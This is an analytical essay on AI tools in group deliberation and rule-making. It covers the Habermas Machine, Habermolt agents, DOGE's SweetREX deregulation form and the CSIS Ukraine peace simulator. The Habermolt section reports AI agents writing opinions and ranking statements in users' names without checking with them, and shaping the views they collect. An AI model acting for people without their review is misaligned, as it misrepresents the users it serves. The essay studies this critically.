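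When a minority position becomes a majority one, a reviewer should ask whether bias in the machine's statements contributed to the change. Tessler and colleagues tested this by checking whether groups moved further when the machine's statements leaned towards one side. The estimated effect was in that direction but was too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p = 0.152). This is only partly reassuring, so an institution using such a system on a live policy question should repeat the test with more groups.

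### Is agreement the right thing to select for?

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design gives too much weight to agreement and limits participation to a private exchange. People give opinions and grade statements, and the machine does the rest. In *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra similarly objects to treating people as "isolated information processors". He points out that the experiments never measured whether participants came to trust or respect one another, and worries that people who regard the machine as neutral will examine its statements less closely.

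Tessler and colleagues note that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without agreeing with all of it. But the selection rule does not test for this. A draft that states the real dispute is kept only if the reward model predicts that members will rank it highly, and a vaguer draft may be predicted to rank higher.

In 2026, members of the team accepted that private, written exchanges lose much of the trust and empathy that people build face to face, but said it was an open question whether a good proposal needs that trust and empathy. They also argued that meetings disadvantage everyone who can't attend, and that the machine's statements are only proposals for people to revise or reject. For groups of a thousand, they suggested 100 tables of ten, with two further rounds to merge the tables' statements, so that participants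 could inspect the text at each level.

The critics are right about what people gain from talking to each other, but losing that matters less for a technical rule than for a peace agreement whose signatories must live beside each other. The point about neutrality applies to both. The team's most useful concession was on this point. They acknowledged that the original system did nothing to make the 16 candidates diverse beyond blocking exact repeats, and they proposed showing people the machine's predictions of their preferences so that they could correct them. A negotiator who sees that the software has ranked a security guarantee ninth on her behalf can object before the guarantee is dropped.

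### When software also judges for the parties

The Habermas Machine at least asks people to rank the shortlisted statements. Some newer systems delegate the ranking to AI too. Low, Duys and colleagues built one such system, a public website called Habermolt, and studied it in *HABERMOLT* (2026). Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes. The agent can then join discussions on a schedule without asking again. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a group statement, and ranks the available statements. The Schulze method picks the winner from the rankings.

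Users can edit everything their agent produces, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. But only eight of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site had ever revised one. The filter therefore ran almost entirely on rankings that no affected person had checked. The platform itself supplied some entries in those rankings, because it places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agent ranks it.

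The agents' opinions were also suspiciously alike. On a scale where 1 is the closest match in meaning, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user on the topic. The second figure comes from only 33 opinions. Still, in one discussion 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, which resembles the convergence Helming and Marsh describe among chatbot users.

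Low and colleagues used ten real discussions to compare ten ways of dividing the work between those who write statements and those who choose among them. Two language models judged the results. Both rated the website's method the most representative, but gave its statements 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Statements from a single model prompted to "be specific" scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between representativeness and usefulness.

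That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the two judges disagreed about how representative the specific statements were. One preferred them to a plain baseline in 26% of its consistent verdicts, and the other in 87%. No users took part in the judging.

In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, an account of their own project, Low and Duys acknowledge that the ranking favours bland statements that nobody objects to. They also describe how an agent can shape the opinion it is meant to collect. A parent leans towards banning social media for under-15s when the agent asks about children's mental health, but against a ban when it asks about state control of teenagers. They add that predicting somebody's preferences falls well short of having a mandate to act for them.

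A larger experiment shows how the settings of such agents can decide the result. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, first let agents for simulated people draft policy statements. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers then made the task harder by asking the agents to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, and ran 5,947 simulated discussions. They measured a person's influence by how close the final budget came to that person's own:

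similarity = 100 − ½ Σ|pᵢ − gᵢ|

where pᵢ is the percentage the person wanted for priority *i* and gᵢ is the percentage the group gave it. Someone who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got an even split would score 80.

People had more influence when they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence when their agent spoke later or ran on one particular company's model. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference. A party could therefore have less influence over a shortlist because its agent spoke first or ran on a weaker model, and reviewers would not be able to tell from the final text.

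Anthis and colleagues also tried the process with 746 real people. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy. Agents therefore closed just over half of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. The paper's headline figure of 68% comes from a separate questionnaire. People who participated directly joined four AI agents, so the study did not test agents against a meeting of people.

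Some participants complained that they had lost control, and one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Those with less cooperative agents were keener on having an agent speak for them. If everyone learns this, they all have a reason to make their agents more stubborn. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting the number of turns each agent gets, but have not tested this. *Agora* (2026) instead uses AI characters to teach people to find consensus themselves.

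AI representatives can reasonably flag candidates that an absent group might object to, so that a reviewer sees more of them, but they should not have the power to delete any. When a candidate would bind a Tribe, a town or a government, someone with a mandate from that body should read the shortlist and be able to look through the discarded candidates.

### Who should hold the filter

| Who filters | Main strength | Main danger |
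|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can apply the same rule to every candidate and repeat it exactly | Settles a political question in a line of code |
| Agency staff | Know the law and what the agency can carry out | Drop ideas that would embarrass the agency or create work for it |
| A mixed panel | Its members notice different gaps | Works slowly, and whoever appoints it can tilt it |
| The affected parties | Know what they can accept | Strike out candidates for tactical reasons |

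Giving each party a veto can remove nearly every candidate, even though it sounds fair. If seven parties each strike out half of 10,000 candidates, and their objections are unrelated, about 78 remain. If two of the parties want opposite things, there may be none left.

No single option in the table is good enough for a contested decision, so it makes sense to divide the job. The developer removes exact duplicates and candidates that break the fixed limits approved before the search. Agency staff mark candidates with legal or practical problems but leave them in the pool. A mixed panel then chooses the rule for the main cut, including any robustness rule, before its members know which candidates each rule would favour.

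Each party should also have the right to restore one discarded candidate to the shortlist. In the example with a status quo of 20, restoring a single option at 50 is enough to undo the proposer's advantage. A right to add candidates is safer than a right to strike them, because decision-makers who know what they want can ignore an unwelcome addition but can't choose one that has been removed. With the seven Colorado River states, this would add up to seven candidates to the shortlist. A group that will vote on the shortlist should settle the voting rule first, because extra options can create the circular majorities that Romer and Rosenthal describe.

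For a routine rule with no organised opposition, a panel is probably unnecessary. Agency staff can choose the shortlist, provided somebody outside their office checks the candidates they dropped.

### Sampling the discards

When the pool is small, a person can check all of it. The 15 losing drafts from one of the Habermas Machine's simulated elections come to about 1,900 words, which a person can read in under ten minutes. An institution could also ask a few groups to rank all 16 drafts themselves and see how often their choice matches the machine's. That would test the reward model directly on the people whose views it predicts.

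With 10,000 discards, reviewers have to take a sample. The panel should first write down what counts as viable, for example "lawful, workable and good enough to show the decision-maker". It then draws 300 discards at random and has people read them without seeing their scores.

Suppose they find no viable candidate. If a share *p* of all the discards were viable, the chance of drawing 300 with none among them would be (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

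p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

So the panel can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the discards are viable. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives roughly the same limit. But 1% of 10,000 is still up to about 100 candidates, any of which might have been better than the ones on the shortlist. If a sample of the same size from the Colorado search's quarter of a million simulations also contained no viable candidates, up to about 2,500 could still be viable.

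The limit falls slowly as reviewers read more. Lowering it from 100 candidates to about 10 takes a sample of roughly 2,500. To have a 95% chance of finding a single viable candidate among the 10,000, reviewers would have to read 9,500. A sample can therefore show that a filter is not discarding many good candidates, but not that the best one survived.

The calculation also assumes that the readers recognise every viable candidate they read. If they miss half, the limit doubles to about 2%, or 200 candidates, which is one reason to test their accuracy separately.

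A random sample is likely to miss rare kinds of candidate, so the panel should also choose some candidates deliberately. It should include those just below the cut-off, because a small scoring error could have excluded them. It should also include those that one party is predicted to rank first and another last, since they may contain the trade that the negotiation is about. The panel must keep these deliberately chosen candidates out of the 1% calculation, which holds only for the random sample.

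If the random sample turns up one viable candidate, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or nearly 160 in 10,000. The panel should restore that candidate and find out why it was dropped. If the scorer was at fault, the developer can fix it and filter the whole pool again. The panel then needs a fresh random sample, because the developer used the old one to fix the scorer.

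## Designing the reviewer's form: defaults, reasons and time

Candidates that survive the filter usually reach a reviewer on a form, and how the form presents its questions affects the answers. The best-documented example is SweetREX, a tool that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, pitched to HUD staff in the summer of 2025 as a solution for "regulation extermination". FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* traces the name to Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate. The instructions and slides, released through a records request, show what a reviewer had to read, click and write for each proposed deletion.

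### From one row to a final rule

SweetREX examines a regulation one numbered section, such as § 110.5, at a time. The software receives the section's text along with the statutes that the regulation cites as its authority, and produces a spreadsheet with one row per section. Each row has a summary, a recommendation to keep, delete or partly delete the section, and the reasons for it. Staff respond in yellow cells, and the software ignores edits anywhere else.

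Take an invented example. A HUD section makes local housing agencies keep inspection records for three years. The statute lets the housing secretary set rules on record-keeping but mentions no period. Under *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, the reviewer guide, the section would go through these steps:

1. The software answers the question "Statutorily Required" with YES or NO. Here it would probably answer NO, because Congress allowed such a rule without demanding one.
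2. A policy reviewer selects AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE. EXCLUDE removes the section from the exercise, for instance because another rulemaking already covers it.
3. If the section stays, the reviewer looks at the clauses that the software has marked for deletion, restores any that should remain and adds others that could go.
4. The reviewer recommends a legal route. A notice of proposed rulemaking asks for public comments before anything changes. A direct final rule skips the proposal and suits changes that nobody is likely to contest. An interim final rule takes effect on publication and collects comments afterwards.
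5. The policy leads and the program's lead lawyer each mark their review as complete.
6. The legal team uploads the spreadsheet. The software returns a marked-up regulation, a draft proposal and a draft direct final rule. Lawyers edit these and send them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations.
7. When the comment period ends, the software sorts the public's comments into groups of similar arguments. The lawyers select the arguments that belong in the final rule, and the software drafts it within minutes.

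The software does not enforce the review in Step 5. The guide lists the sign-off columns under tracking for the department's own use and adds that "the AI app does not refer to these", so the software would apparently draft a rule from rows that no lawyer had signed off. Reviewers who disagree write "CONFLICT TO BE RESOLVED" in the same columns, so an open dispute would not stop the draft either. Lawyers can still correct the draft before it leaves the department, but by then they are editing a finished document rather than deciding whether anyone should write it.

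The same software also proposes the deletion, writes the public case for it and summarises the objections, which are jobs an agency would normally want to keep separate.

### Why deleting takes less work than keeping

Langmack, a member of the DOGE team at HUD, emailed colleagues an early version of the instructions in May and June 2025 (Langmack, 2025). This version described the spreadsheets as the work of "the system". Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* infers that this meant an AI tool, and the later SweetREX guide supports the inference because it repeats most of the text word for word. Both versions make deletion the default and ask reviewers to write more to keep a section than to delete it.

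The table shows the four main paths through the form. The times are assumptions, with two minutes allowed for each sentence of explanation and ten minutes, plus reading time, for checking a section clause by clause.

| Software's finding | Reviewer's response | Result | Explanation | Next step | Extra minutes (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | AGREE | Keep | None | Check clauses for partial deletion | 10 |
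| Required | DISAGREE | Delete | About one sentence | Review ends | 2 |
| Not required | AGREE | Delete | None | Review ends | 0 |
| Not required | DISAGREE | Keep | Three to four sentences | Check clauses for partial deletion | 17 |

Deleting a section takes zero or two extra minutes, and keeping it takes ten or seventeen. Even when the software recommends keeping the section, a reviewer in a hurry can save eight minutes by deleting all of it.

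A simple model shows how much the difference in explanations alone could matter. Suppose a reviewer objects only when

p × L > c

where *p* is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the software is wrong, *L* is how much that error would matter and *c* is the effort of objecting. If a reviewer thinks one sentence is worth writing at a 20% chance of error, three and a half sentences are worth writing only at 70%. Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and a conscientious one will write the four sentences anyway. But across a thousand rows, a form that charges more for one answer will get less of it.

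An objection can also lead to a meeting. Under Langmack's instructions, DOGE would go over staff's "suggested changes" with them, joined "at times" by attorneys. Staff who accepted a deletion avoided this meeting. Staff's changes were also only "suggested", and the instructions give no rule for what happens if DOGE and the program staff still disagree after meeting.

The buttons add a risk of mistakes because DISAGREE keeps a section in one row and deletes it in another, depending on the software's finding. The guide has to print "DISAGREE = KEEP" beside one example and "DISAGREE = DELETE" beside another. In the inspection-records example, the finding is correct because no statute requires the three-year rule, but a reviewer who thinks the rule is useful must still select DISAGREE to keep it.

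The form also asks for the most writing from reviewers who want to keep something and for none from those who accept a deletion. This is backwards, because an agency has to give reasons that can survive in court when it repeals a rule but needs no new justification to keep one. When a reviewer accepts a deletion, the reasons in the draft repeal come from the software unless a lawyer replaces them. For individual clauses, the guide treats an explanation as a "note to self" unless the reviewer has added a deletion, so an argument for restoring a clause may never reach the draft.

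The later guide fixes one weakness by asking reviewers to explain when they accept a recommendation but reject its reasoning. This could catch cases where a deletion is sensible but the reason given for it is based on a misreading of the law. It also makes more work for careful reviewers, who have to write an explanation when a careless reviewer would just click AGREE.

Reviewers may rewrite a section only "as a last resort", and may make minor edits only when they follow from a deletion. They therefore choose mostly between deleting a section and keeping it unchanged. If three years is too long to keep inspection records, for example, the obvious answer is to change the number, but these rules discourage that. Romer and Rosenthal's school voters faced a similar choice, and as in their model, the lack of a middle option benefits whoever writes the proposal.

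### Nine criteria, of which four are legal tests

SweetREX checks each section against nine criteria. The guide attributes them to Executive Order 14219 and the Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

| Criterion | The software flags a section that... | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute | Legal |
| 2 | raises serious constitutional concerns or may exceed federal power | Legal |
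| 3 | rests on an unlawful delegation of Congress's power | Legal |
| 4 | settles a major social, political or economic issue without clear authority | Legal |
| 5 | costs private parties more than the public appears to gain | Policy |
| 6 | unjustifiably impedes national interests such as innovation | Policy |
| 7 | places undue burdens on small businesses or private enterprise | Policy |
| 8 | only restates the statute | Drafting |
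| 9 | classifies or treats people differently by race, regardless of intent | Mixed |

Criterion 9 combines several questions. A reader can usually tell from the text whether a rule classifies people by race. Whether the classification is lawful is a legal question, and flagging every such rule for removal is a policy choice.

The designers knew that criteria 5 to 7 were matters of policy, because the wording of each refers to a "high-level" policy consideration or judgement. These three must come from the executive order, not from *Loper Bright*, which requires courts to judge for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its statutory authority and contains no test for burdens on small businesses. A president is entitled to set such priorities, but a reviewer should be able to see which objections come from a statute and which come from the White House.

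The slides list two inputs for the software's analysis, the regulation and the text of the relevant statutes. Neither would show how much a rule costs a landlord or how many tenants it protects. DOGE planned to add some economic analysis at the drafting stage, but when the software applied criterion 5 to choose deletions, it would have had to estimate costs and benefits from legal text and whatever the model had learned in training.

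Even the legal criteria were worded more firmly in the copy given to staff reviewers than in DOGE's own slides. In the slides, criterion 3 covers a regulation that "appears based on" an unlawful delegation and "seems to make" decisions that belong to Congress. In the reviewers' copy, the regulation "is based on" an unlawful delegation and "makes" those decisions.

None of the nine criteria matches the question at the top of the form. Whether a statute requires a rule, whether a statute allows it and whether it does any good are separate questions. No statute requires the inspection-records rule, but a statute allows it and it probably does some good. The form covers only whether a rule is required and turns a NO into a proposed deletion, so the discretion that Congress gave the department counts against the rule. Reviewers can object that a section is "necessary for another reason", but they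 then have to write the longer explanation.

A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that *Loper Bright* only vaguely describes the ways Congress can delegate authority, and that a language model could not make reasoned judgements about them. Language models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so an agency would need to test that claim on a current one, but a better model would not remove the bias in the form.

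### How long a reviewer had

In its presentation, DOGE set a goal of cutting about 100,000 of some 200,000 federal regulations by January 2026. According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, the presentation also reported decisions on 1,083 sections at HUD in under two weeks. HUD has not published the number of reviewers. The table shows the average time available for each section, assuming ten working days with six hours of review a day.

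| Assumed team | One reader per section | A policy reader and a lawyer per section |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 10 minutes | 5 minutes each |
| 5 people | 17 minutes | 8 minutes each |
| 10 people | 33 minutes | 17 minutes each |
| 20 people | 66 minutes | 33 minutes each |

A 400-word section and 2,000 words of statute take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. With five people and one reader per section, each reader then has seven minutes to work out what the rule does, look for other rules that depend on it and choose. Writing three and a half sentences, at the assumed two minutes each, would take all seven minutes.

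The calculation may be unfair to HUD. The two weeks might cover only the software's run, or the count might include sections that staff had already studied. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* reports that employees said the project began about three months before the story appeared. A longer review would have given staff more time per section. HUD declined to say how many regulations it was examining or how far along it was.

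DOGE's own estimate of staff time is hard to pin down. One slide compares the average hours per section with and without the tool. In the text of the released file, which a machine read from page images, the totals are 30 hours and 1.2 hours. That would be a 96% saving and a 25-fold rise in output, but the slide claims 93% and 15-fold. FedScoop reports 36 hours and 2.4 hours from the presentation, and these fit both claims:

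1 − 2.4/36 = 93.3%

36/2.4 = 15

The most likely explanation is that the machine misread part of the slide. The machine's text assigns 30 hours without the tool and 1.2 hours with it to drafting the proposal, handling comments and drafting the final rule. It shows zeros for researching the statute and selecting what to keep. If FedScoop's totals are right, that research and selection took the missing 6 hours without the tool and 1.2 hours with it. Someone with the original image could check this.

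The 36 and 2.4 hours probably cover the whole process, because the slide gives 0.2 hours (12 minutes) for comments. FedScoop presents the two figures as the time needed to review more than 100,000 public comments, but Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports less than half an hour for that many.

On this reading, DOGE allowed 72 minutes per section for checking the research and choosing what to keep. The 1,083 sections would need about 1,300 hours, or 22 people for the assumed ten days. If the zeros are correct, DOGE's estimate included no staff time for choosing what to keep, although DOGE said staff controlled that choice.

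The starting figures also look unreliable. The slide's estimate for analysing comments is ten hours, but the former Labor Department official told FedScoop that it often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted out quickly. Such a low estimate makes the tool look less useful than it might be, so ignorance of the work seems a more likely explanation than salesmanship. That also gives reason to doubt the estimate of how long review takes with the tool.

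### The errors staff found

*DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, a Washington Post report, quotes a HUD employee who took part in the review. The software's output included several claims that the people who wrote the regulations had misunderstood the law. In "a couple places", the employee said, the software misread language and wrongly placed it outside the statute.

One anonymous account is not enough to establish an error rate, and neither DOGE nor HUD has published one. If 2% of the HUD findings were wrong, about 22 sections would be misjudged, and the same rate among 100,000 deletions would mean 2,000 mistakes. A rule wrongly judged to be outside the statute is deleted unless someone takes the extra time to object, whereas a rule wrongly judged to be required stays in force, and the clause check gives staff another chance to notice the error.

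The employee's account also counts in the tool's favour, since someone read the statute closely enough to catch the mistakes. It doesn't show how many other mistakes got through, or whether the people who found these had more time than their colleagues.

### The case for the form

When the story broke, a HUD spokesperson told the Post that the tool was meant to add to the "judgement, discretion and expertise of staff", not replace them, The Daily Beast reports. In the slides, agency policy and legal teams make all the decisions. According to the Post, DOGE also presented the tool as "vetted and endorsed" by four of its lawyers.

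On paper, staff could restore a clause, keep a section or remove it from the exercise, and lawyers could rewrite every draft. A proposed rule would still need White House review and, in most cases, public comment. The software also did some useful work, because finding the statute behind a regulation is slow and the spreadsheet placed the relevant provisions beside each recommendation.

There is also a respectable argument for the tilt itself. Rules accumulate, and the office that wrote a rule is seldom the first to notice that it no longer serves a purpose. Staff who are free to leave every rule in place may do so. Some legislatures address this with sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless somebody makes the case for renewing it. A government that won an election on a promise to deregulate can reasonably ask officials to justify what they want to keep.

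But that argument defends a presumption chosen by political leaders, not the claim that agency teams make all the decisions. If DOGE sets the presumption, limits the time and reviews the objections, then it has made part of each decision and should say so. A sunset clause also puts the burden in a law that the public can read, whereas HUD's version was in the instructions to a spreadsheet.

The claim would be true if a reviewer's decision to keep a section stood until a named superior overruled it in writing, reviewers had enough time to read the statute, the sign-off column actually stopped the drafting, and deletion targets stayed out of the review. In its slides, DOGE offered to help agencies "easily meet" a ratio of ten cuts for every new rule and "go far beyond" an overdue 60-day plan. Those targets would make reviewers hesitate to raise a long list of objections.

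HUD could test the claim by counting how many of the 1,083 recommendations staff rejected and how many of those rejections survived the meetings with DOGE. If staff rejected 150 recommendations and 140 of those rejections survived, the teams were largely in charge, but if only 20 survived, they were advisers.

### A form that does not favour either answer

An agency should try the form proposed below on a small batch of sections before relying on it. The form keeps the useful parts of SweetREX, including the search for statutory authority, but changes the order of the work and the effort each answer takes.

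| Step | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | The section and the statutes, without the software's finding or colleagues' comments | Does a statute require the section? Does one allow it? Keep, change, delete or unsure, with two sentences and a citation |
| Comparison | The software's finding, with legal and policy grounds in separate columns | A final choice and, if it differs from the first, what changed the reviewer's mind |
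| Consequences | Other rules that refer to the section, and any evidence on costs and benefits | For a section to keep, which clauses could go. For one to delete, who loses a protection or gains relief |
| Sign-off | The complete row | Separate approvals from a policy lead and a lawyer, without which the software cannot draft |

The software locks the reviewer's first judgement before it shows its own finding. A person who reads "not required by statute" before reading the statute tends to look for confirmation. Colleagues' comments can have the same effect. Under the HUD guide, everyone writes on one shared spreadsheet in different font colours. The new form hides each reviewer's comments until the others working on that row have locked theirs.

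On the form, choosing KEEP always keeps the item and choosing DELETE always removes it. For either choice, the reviewer gives a two-sentence reason that cites particular words in the statute or the evidence. The citation matters more than the length, because a reviewer can paste the same two sentences into a hundred rows, but a supervisor can quickly check whether a cited passage supports the reason. CHANGE has equal standing with the other two options, so a reviewer who thinks inspection records should be kept for two years can propose that directly.

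Each choice also leads to a similar amount of further work. Under the HUD guide, reviewers who keep a section must search it for more deletions, but they have nothing further to do for a section they delete. On this form, a reviewer who deletes a section must find out what depends on it, which should take about as long as checking the clauses of a section that stays.

No form can remove the default completely. An existing regulation remains in force until a new rule repeals it, so a blank row always leaves the current law in place. An office that dislikes the exercise could exploit this by never finishing. A row left blank or marked unsure should therefore go to a named supervisor after a fixed number of days, and the supervisor should have to choose and give reasons like any other reviewer. Until the supervisor chooses, the row must not count as a decision to delete or to keep.

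Recording the first judgement also lets the agency measure how far the software moves its staff:

switch rate = (rows changed to match the software) / (rows where the first judgement differed from the software)

Suppose reviewers' first answers differ from the software's on 200 rows, and they end up accepting its answer on 140 of them. The switch rate is 70%. The old form can't be used to calculate this rate because it records only reviewers' answers after they have seen the recommendation. The reviewers may have switched because the software found provisions they had missed, or they may have given in. To find out, a lawyer who has seen neither answer could examine 30 of the 140 rows.

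Reviewers may resent the extra step of giving their own judgement first. Some will enter a quick guess and wait for the software's answer, and others will defend their first answer out of pride. Requiring a citation makes guessing harder, and letting reviewers change their answer without penalty should make them less defensive. A reviewer could also ask another chatbot for the first judgement, which would defeat the purpose. The agency would have to forbid this and accept that some people will do it anyway.

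The larger burden is reviewers' time. If a reviewer needs 30 minutes per section for the first judgement and 15 for the rest, the 1,083 HUD sections would take about 812 hours. Five people working six hours a day would finish in 27 working days, within the 60 calendar days the president gave agencies to produce a deregulation plan. A full legal reading of every section would double the work. An agency could limit full readings to sections that a reviewer wants to delete or that the software flagged under criteria 1 to 4, and use a shorter form for sections that merely repeat a statute.

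Reviewing all 200,000 regulations at 45 minutes each would take 150,000 hours, or about 100 people working for a year. That is a modest team for a government proposing to repeal half its rules, but it would not have finished by DOGE's deadline.

### What became of SweetREX

It is unclear whether HUD ever put the tool into regular use. When FedScoop asked in 2026, the department's press office did not respond, and HUD's public inventory of AI uses did not list SweetREX. A person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, shows whether SweetREX led HUD to write or repeal any rule.

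The government-wide target seems to have shrunk from 100,000. The administration's July 2026 regulatory plan aimed at 702 federal rules, according to *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026). The two figures may count different things, though, since one new rule can repeal dozens of sections.

The idea has outlasted the HUD pitch. Langmack's LinkedIn profile lists him as executive director of deregulation AI at the White House budget office. Records Democracy Forward obtained from the Department of Veterans Affairs confirm that the department used AI to repeal internal guidance.

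A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2026 would have AI review federal regulations every year. According to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026), the budget office would run the process, and the agency responsible for a rule would decide whether to act on the software's advice. The sponsors say they do not want "automatic cuts". If an agency took no action, the rule would stay in force, whereas at HUD a proposed deletion stood unless a reviewer objected.

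## Presenting scores and heatmaps to decision-makers

SweetREX reviewers at least saw the text of each section beside the software's recommendation. People comparing whole peace agreements or river plans often see a heatmap or another chart instead, and they rarely learn who decided how to score each party's likely reaction and which colours to give the scores.

### What the peace simulator shows

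The *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*, from the Futures Lab at CSIS, has three panels. The left panel lists 20 articles (clauses): four on territory and sovereignty, seven on security, six on the economy and three on justice. A user drags articles into the middle panel to build a draft. Symbols under each article show how Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe would react, with a green tick for support, a red cross for opposition and a yellow question mark for willingness to negotiate.

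The right-hand panel is a radar chart, which plots each party's scores, from 0 to 10, as distances from the centre. The green area shows satisfaction (how far the draft meets a party's core interests), and the blue area shows negotiability (how willing the party is to compromise). A red dashed line marks the satisfaction level below which a party would probably leave the talks. CSIS bases this line on each party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, meaning what the party could expect without a deal.

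When a party falls below the line, the user can press "Optimize Draft", which highlights in yellow the articles for which several parties have acceptable satisfaction and high negotiability. The user then decides whether to swap any of them in.

The red line is the chart's best feature because it shows when a party is likely to refuse, however satisfied the others are. The blue area is more of a problem. In CSIS's example, high satisfaction and low negotiability would indicate that Russia was taking a hard line, while moderate satisfaction and higher negotiability would indicate that Ukraine had room to compromise. A mediator who reads the chart this way will ask the more flexible party for the next concession, which rewards a reputation for stubbornness.

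CSIS's published methodology doesn't state the score at which a question mark becomes a tick or how the chart combines the scores of several articles. A reviewer would need to know both. Suppose the chart averages the scores. An article that leaves Russia in control of occupied land might score 1 for Ukraine. Adding three popular articles that score 8 each, such as the return of deported children, would raise Ukraine's average to 6.25. The chart would look much better for Ukraine, but the draft would still contain the article most likely to make Kyiv refuse.

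### Where the scores came from and who received them

According to The Economist's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025), a language model can draft an agreement from the user's preferences and score its parts from one to ten. The article lists four sources of data for the model. A lab recorded how 45 experts played "Hetman's Shadow", a tabletop game in which Russia, Ukraine and their allies bargain over a settlement. It added specialists' answers to a questionnaire about possible trade-offs, analyses of media coverage, and a database of 374 peace agreements and ceasefires.

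According to the lab's own methodology, the satisfaction and negotiability scores come from a survey of policy specialists and people close to the negotiations. The researchers combined the answers using Bayesian item response theory, a statistical method that allows for differences between raters. The two accounts may describe different versions of the tool. A negotiator needs to know which version they are using, because "Russia: 7" could be the judgement of people who have dealt with the Kremlin or the output of a model based on news coverage of it.

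According to The Economist, the lab gave the model to government negotiators from Ukraine, the United States and Europe, while the public can use a limited "dashboard" version. Russia is not among the recipients. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer gains from knowing what the other side will accept, and an estimate of the minimum Russia would accept is that kind of information. Officials at the White House's National Security Council offered guidance during the Biden administration, and WBGO's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* reports that the Pentagon's AI office has funded the lab's experiments with AI in diplomacy. None of this makes the scores wrong, but Ukrainian officials might reasonably ask who estimated the minimum their country would accept.

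Neither CSIS nor The Economist reports what the negotiators did with the tool. The best-documented use of the ratings is by the lab itself, which applied them to President Trump's peace plan in November 2025. In CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?*, experts rated Ukraine's satisfaction with a cap on its armed forces as close to zero, and the use of Ukraine's gas pipelines to supply Europe as highly negotiable and reasonably satisfying for all four parties.

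The same analysis shows how a single score can obscure a party's views on individual terms. Trump's plan set the cap at 600,000 troops, which CSIS notes could still leave Ukraine with one of the world's ten largest armies. The simulator's article combines limits on troop numbers, missiles and Western weapons, so a near-zero rating for it is little evidence of how Ukraine would regard a cap of 600,000.

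### Three drafts and a defence pact

In a separate exercise, described in CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, two of the lab's researchers, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen, had a language model write whole agreements. They gave it 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks. They asked it first for the common features of past agreements, then for the main issues in Ukraine and the likely obstacles, and finally for three agreements, each more ambitious than the last.

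| Draft | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Minimalist | Ceasefire and Russian withdrawal, with no security guarantees or international monitoring |
| Moderate | Adds a buffer zone, monitoring, a non-aggression pact and Ukrainian neutrality. Ukraine recovers only some of its land |
| Comprehensive | Adds a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia, Russian recognition of Ukraine's borders, and accountability for war crimes |

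The comprehensive draft would score well on a checklist because it has the most provisions. But its main security guarantee is a pact that would make Ukraine rely for its defence on Russia, which invaded it. The researchers judged that the pact conflicted with Ukrainian and Western preferences, and prompted the model for an alternative closer to Ukraine's interests. The new draft dropped the pact and left Ukraine free to join NATO later, but also committed it to staying "nonaligned". The researchers noted that these two terms seem incompatible.

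Expert review therefore removed a term that Kyiv was very unlikely to accept and found a contradiction in its replacement. It also changed the model's task by prompting it for a deal that was better for one side. An adviser to Ukraine can properly request that, but a mediator who saw only the fourth draft would not know about the request, so the prompt should appear beside the draft.

The review also missed a likely Russian objection. All three original drafts, even the minimalist one, have Russian troops leaving. In October 2025, experts surveyed by CSIS considered full withdrawal with comprehensive accountability for war crimes improbable in the near term, but the earlier report raises no such concern about the withdrawal. Reynolds and Jensen evidently noticed a term that was bad for Ukraine more readily than one Russia was likely to refuse. They recommend that diplomats and military leaders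 check such drafts for feasibility, and a Russia specialist reading from Moscow's side would also help.

### Two agreements and six ways to compare them

Suppose four parties, A to D, rate two agreements from 1 to 10. Agreement X scores 9, 9, 9 and 3. Agreement Y scores 6, 7, 6 and 7.

| Rule | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7.5 | 6.5 | X |
| Lowest score | 3 | 6 | Y |
| Green cells, if green starts at 7 | 3 | 2 | X |
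| Green cells, if green starts at 6 | 3 | 4 | Y |
| Product of gains, if no deal is worth 1 to each party | 1,024 | 900 | X |
| Product of gains, if no deal is worth 2 to each party | 343 | 400 | Y |

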